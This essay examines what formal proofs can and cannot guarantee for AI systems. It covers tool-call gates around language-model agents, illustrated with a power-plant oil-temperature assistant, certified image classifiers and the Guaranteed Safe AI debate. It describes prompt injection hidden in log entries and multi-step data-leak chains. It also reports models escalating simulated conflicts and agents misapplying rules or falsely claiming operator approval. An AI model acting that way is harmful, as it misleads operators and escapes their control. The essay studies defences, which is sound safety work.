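Suppose adding a layer to an old aircraft costs $10 million: $3 million to measure the aircraft and build a model, $2 million for hazard analysis and specification, $2 million for the proof, $2 million for flight tests and $1 million for approval. If AI made the proof free, the project would still cost $8 million. The saving is larger for a layer that needs frequent new proofs, or for a company that can use the same proved code on many machines.

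Making proofs less work to produce helps most with software, including the filter's code, the code that connects it to sensors and actuators, and the operating system it runs on. It helps less with a neural controller that has its own stability proof, because much of the work there is numerical computation, which took 58 hours for one simulated quadrotor. An AI might find a better way to state the condition, but the verifier still has to check the whole region after each retraining.

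AI can also draft documents and suggest hazards that engineers have missed, which may reduce those costs somewhat. It cannot shorten a refuelling cycle or measure how an aircraft's brakes wear, and it does not give a buyer any right to the manufacturer's data. Approval could even slow down at first. If suppliers begin to submit proofs with millions of lines, authorities will need people who can judge the specifications, and the Pentagon's test office has half the staff it had in early 2025.

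## Can language models and decision-support tools be given such a layer?

Engineers can prove which files a language model can read, which commands it can send and in what order. They cannot yet prove that its advice is sound. For a model that writes intelligence summaries, a proof can cover its access to documents but not the content of the summaries.

### Why the control methods do not carry over

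The text of a conversation so far could serve as its state. But as the first section explained, engineers have no equation for how a reader will react and no agreed definition of harm. An analyst who reads that activity at a port has increased may request another satellite pass, warn a commander or do nothing, depending on what else she has read that morning.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so applying the rule would require a very detailed model of the world. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Engineers could use something easier to measure, such as a list of banned phrases, but a system that optimises against such a substitute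 tends to find cases where the substitute no longer matches the harm.

"Misleading" is just as hard to define. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Similarly, an assessment could mislead even if every sentence in it were true, for example by listing three reports of troops moving towards a border and omitting a fourth that they have gone home.

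Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that such limits are theoretical as well as practical. It reports that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The missing definition is a more serious obstacle than NP-completeness, which alone would not rule out a proof, since engineers can verify small neural networks even though that problem is also NP-complete.

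Testing is the main alternative to a certified layer for decision-support tools. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study that put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of simulated nations. All five escalated conflicts to a statistically significant degree. Those models are now several generations old, and nobody can tell from a newer model's weights whether it would do the same.

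### What can be proved about the software around a model

Language models that act, usually called agents, do so through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "set oil temperature to 45". *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains why instructions alone are a weak safeguard. An airline's booking tool may carry out any correctly formatted request, while the rule against cancelling a non-refundable ticket exists only in a document the model is told to follow. If the model misapplies the rule, the tool cancels the ticket without showing an error.

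The remedy is a gate, a small conventional program that allows or refuses each call. It works like a safety filter, but its state consists of records, such as which files the agent has read and which approvals it has received. Engineers know exactly how these records change because they wrote the rules. *ActGov* (2026) describes a gate that reduces the agent's history to a finite set of records and uses only those to decide. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts from tool results and from the user, never from the model's claims. If the model writes that an operator has approved a change, the gate ignores that statement. Each decision takes microseconds and does not involve a language model.

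A gate can also control what a model reads. The Cipher Brief warns that an AI tool may have access to sources its user is not cleared to see, and may reveal them in a summary. A gate can check the user's clearance before each document reaches the model. *Tether* (2026) includes proofs that a policy keeps data labelled secret out of the agent's working text. Such a proof depends on the labels, so the gate would let the model read ten unclassified delivery records that might together reveal where a unit is based.

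### A maintenance assistant at a power plant

Suppose a power plant has an assistant that reads sensor logs and recommends maintenance. It can also change one setpoint, the temperature of the oil that lubricates the turbine's bearings. The gate enforces three rules:

- The assistant may read the sensor log and no other files.
- It may propose a new temperature, which the gate shows to the operator named on the day's roster. If she approves, the gate records her name, the value and the time.
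- It may change the setpoint only to a value between 40 and 50 °C that she approved in the last ten minutes. Each approval works once.

The property to prove is that the setpoint always stays between 40 and 50 °C and that every change matches an approval by the named operator. This is true at the start, when the setpoint is 45 °C and nobody has changed it. If it is true before an action, it is still true afterwards, because reading the log changes nothing, an approval adds a record but leaves the setpoint alone, and the gate lets a change through only if it meets the third rule. The property therefore holds after any number of actions in any order.

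This proof, like a safety filter's, holds whatever the language model does. *Tether* uses this kind of argument for action sequences of any length. A language model either writes the proof for the proof checker Lean to verify or suggests a sequence of actions that would break the rule.

Small differences in the rules matter. If the third rule required only that some approval come before each change, an approval for 42 °C would let the assistant set 50 °C. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a similar gap in a filter for laboratory equipment. The filter's stored approvals do not expire, so a script approved earlier could still run after the operator tightens the limits, unless the operator cancels the approval by hand. At the power plant, engineers might lower the maximum to 47 °C because a bearing is running hot. The gate must then apply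 the new limit when the assistant makes the change, even if the operator approved 49 °C five minutes earlier.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a similar arrangement on a real test plant that supplies very dry air using commercial equipment. All the agent's commands go through one path, where software checks whether the agent may change the setting, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently intervened. The software also limits the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforces a wait between changes. The power plant would need such limits too, because the range alone would let the assistant swing the oil temperature between 40 and 50 °C all day if the operator kept approving the changes.

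| What could go wrong at the power plant | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The assistant sets the oil to 70 °C | Yes |
| Text hidden in a log entry tells the assistant to change the setpoint without asking | Yes |
| The assistant opens personnel files | Yes |
| The assistant recommends 50 °C when 42 °C would be right, and the operator approves | No |
| The operator follows bad advice and closes a valve by hand | No, because the action does not pass through the gate |
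| The assistant fails to mention a rising vibration reading | No |
| A faulty sensor or an intruder puts false readings in the log | No |
| Someone else uses the operator's password | No |
| A worn bearing cannot tolerate 50 °C | No; this needs a model of the turbine |

The first three rows also assume that the gate's code and the computer work correctly and that the assistant has no other route to the controls.

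Bad advice that the operator accepts is probably the most important gap. If the assistant makes 20 recommendations a day, 1% of them are harmful, and the operator catches 90% of those, she would still accept about seven harmful recommendations a year. The gate limits the damage if they concern the oil temperature, but not if they concern a valve that she turns herself. The Cipher Brief says that organisations should define what a human reviewer is expected to verify. The plant could show the operator the raw readings next to each recommendation, so that she can check it against data the model did not produce.

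### Results from simulated and recorded tests

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, measured how much a safety gate helps when a language model supervises a simulated distillation column. The model chose new targets for the column every five minutes, and the gate tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation against nine constraints. In one group of tests, where the column had to reach unusual targets, the model without a gate accumulated at most about 36% as much error as a well-tuned conventional controller.

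In other conditions, the model without a gate abandoned the required product specification. The gate reduced the 95th-percentile accumulated error in these cases from 11.5 to 0.77. It also corrected 318 proposals that Rosenthal classes as actively harmful. But in 534 of its 590 interventions, the operating target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate also blocked sensible proposals. Designers can avoid much of this blocking by leaving a gap between the target and the limit. The gate used rules and a simulation but had no formal proof, and the study has a single independent author.

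Attackers can also spread a violation over several calls that look harmless individually. An agent might read a confidential file, summarise it and then email the summary. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, STAC, in which such chains succeeded more than 90% of the time. A gate can stop these chains only if it keeps a record of earlier calls. The paper reports tests of this approach on recorded agent runs and concludes that the gate needs reliable information about where each piece of data came from. If the record does not show that the emailed summary came from the confidential file, the gate cannot apply a rule against emailing confidential material.

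### Translating written policies into rules

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary prose. *Reason Less, Verify More* uses four hand-written gates, but writing gates by hand becomes slow when there are hundreds of rules. Other projects have a language model translate the policies into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns instructions into Cedar, an open-source language for access rules from Amazon Web Services. One component writes the rules and others criticise them until they reach a set quality threshold. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy program and formal constraints, then proves that the program meets those constraints before using it to check the agent's actions.

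These proofs don't cover the translation of the policy into rules. Suppose the power plant's policy says that a qualified operator must approve each change, but the translated rule checks only for the job title "operator". The gate could provably enforce that rule and still accept an approval from a trainee with the same title. Someone who knows the plant therefore has to read the translated rules, as with the specifications for AI-written proofs.

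### Certified image classifiers

Surveillance systems use image classifiers to sort pictures into classes such as "truck" and "bus". For a given picture, certified robustness guarantees that no change below a certain size will alter the label. Researchers usually measure the size of a change by squaring the change in every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and chooses the most frequent label. The certified distance is

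r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on how often the winning label appears, p₂ is an upper bound on how often the runner-up appears, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, at least 90% of the copies come out as "truck" and at most 10% as "bus". Then r is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. Because p₁ and p₂ are estimated from random samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty.

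A distance of 0.64 is small. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the picture by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a white sticker over 20 by 20 black pixels moves it by about 35, or 54 times the certified distance, but covers less than 1% of the picture. An enemy who paints the roof of a truck has no reason to stay within 0.64. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, add that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the picture, which happen whenever a drone moves.

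Cullen and colleagues also show that a certified label can be wrong. A classifier that outputs "bus" 75% of the time whatever the picture would receive a certificate with a distance of 0.34 for every picture at the same noise level. A picture that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, and the guarantee then applies to the wrong label. An attacker who can see the certificates can use them to help find pictures that fool the classifier, so Cullen and colleagues advise giving certificates only to trusted users.

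They acknowledge the argument that partial protection is better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent. They think only a missing certificate currently gives reliable information. A surveillance unit could therefore send pictures without certificates to an analyst first, but it should still check the others.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to extend proofs to much more capable and general AI. An AI system of this kind has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

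- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the world, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the car, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is that the car must not hit the wall, and the verifier is the proof about the safe set. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same structure to tasks such as driving, managing data centres, screening synthetic DNA and stabilising the climate. Britain's ARIA funds this kind of work.

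They rank possible versions of each component. World models range from none, through opaque learned simulators, to models that people have fully audited or derived from physics. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. They regard ordinary testing and red-teaming as too weak to count as a guarantee.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe under that model stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The approach is demanding because this bound shrinks with every step. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 8,640 steps in 30 days, so if ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for the month is only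 42%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε below about one in 860,000.

Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's model only has to be right about one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan that might cause harm. Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs openly.

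Engineers who cannot write a world model by hand might train one on data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that engineers can analyse formally as well as use for prediction. But *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not prove a system is safe, because errors elsewhere, from sensing to planning, can still lead to unsafe decisions.

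### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof covered bugs in the program, not whether the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

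Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the necessary models or measure enough data for them. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, engineers would have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. To predict whether a chatbot's answer would misinform people, a model would have to represent anyone who might eventually read it. He expects formal methods to make drones and cars safer, but not to guarantee that they never cause harm.

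Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the safe side. It need not predict an exact temperature if it can correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if so. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann would add a run-time monitor and a backup controller in case the world model is wrong.

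In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, argues that engineers can design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify existing ones. Another commenter answers that proving a program behaves as intended is much easier than proving it harmless to everything else, because the second proof would have to cover unknown bugs in every other computer the program might contact.

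Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

The two sides disagree less about language models than about biology. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, but recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that errs on the safe side. Unlike a layer for a pump, a stability layer for a system that advises people would need such a model.

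Dickson's last objection is that users who receive a proof about an online chatbot cannot tell whether the proof describes the system they are using. Ammann suggests cryptographic checks and tamper-resistant hardware. The power plant's task is easier because its proof concerns a gate that runs on its own computers. Its engineers can inspect that gate even if another company runs the language model and changes it without telling them.
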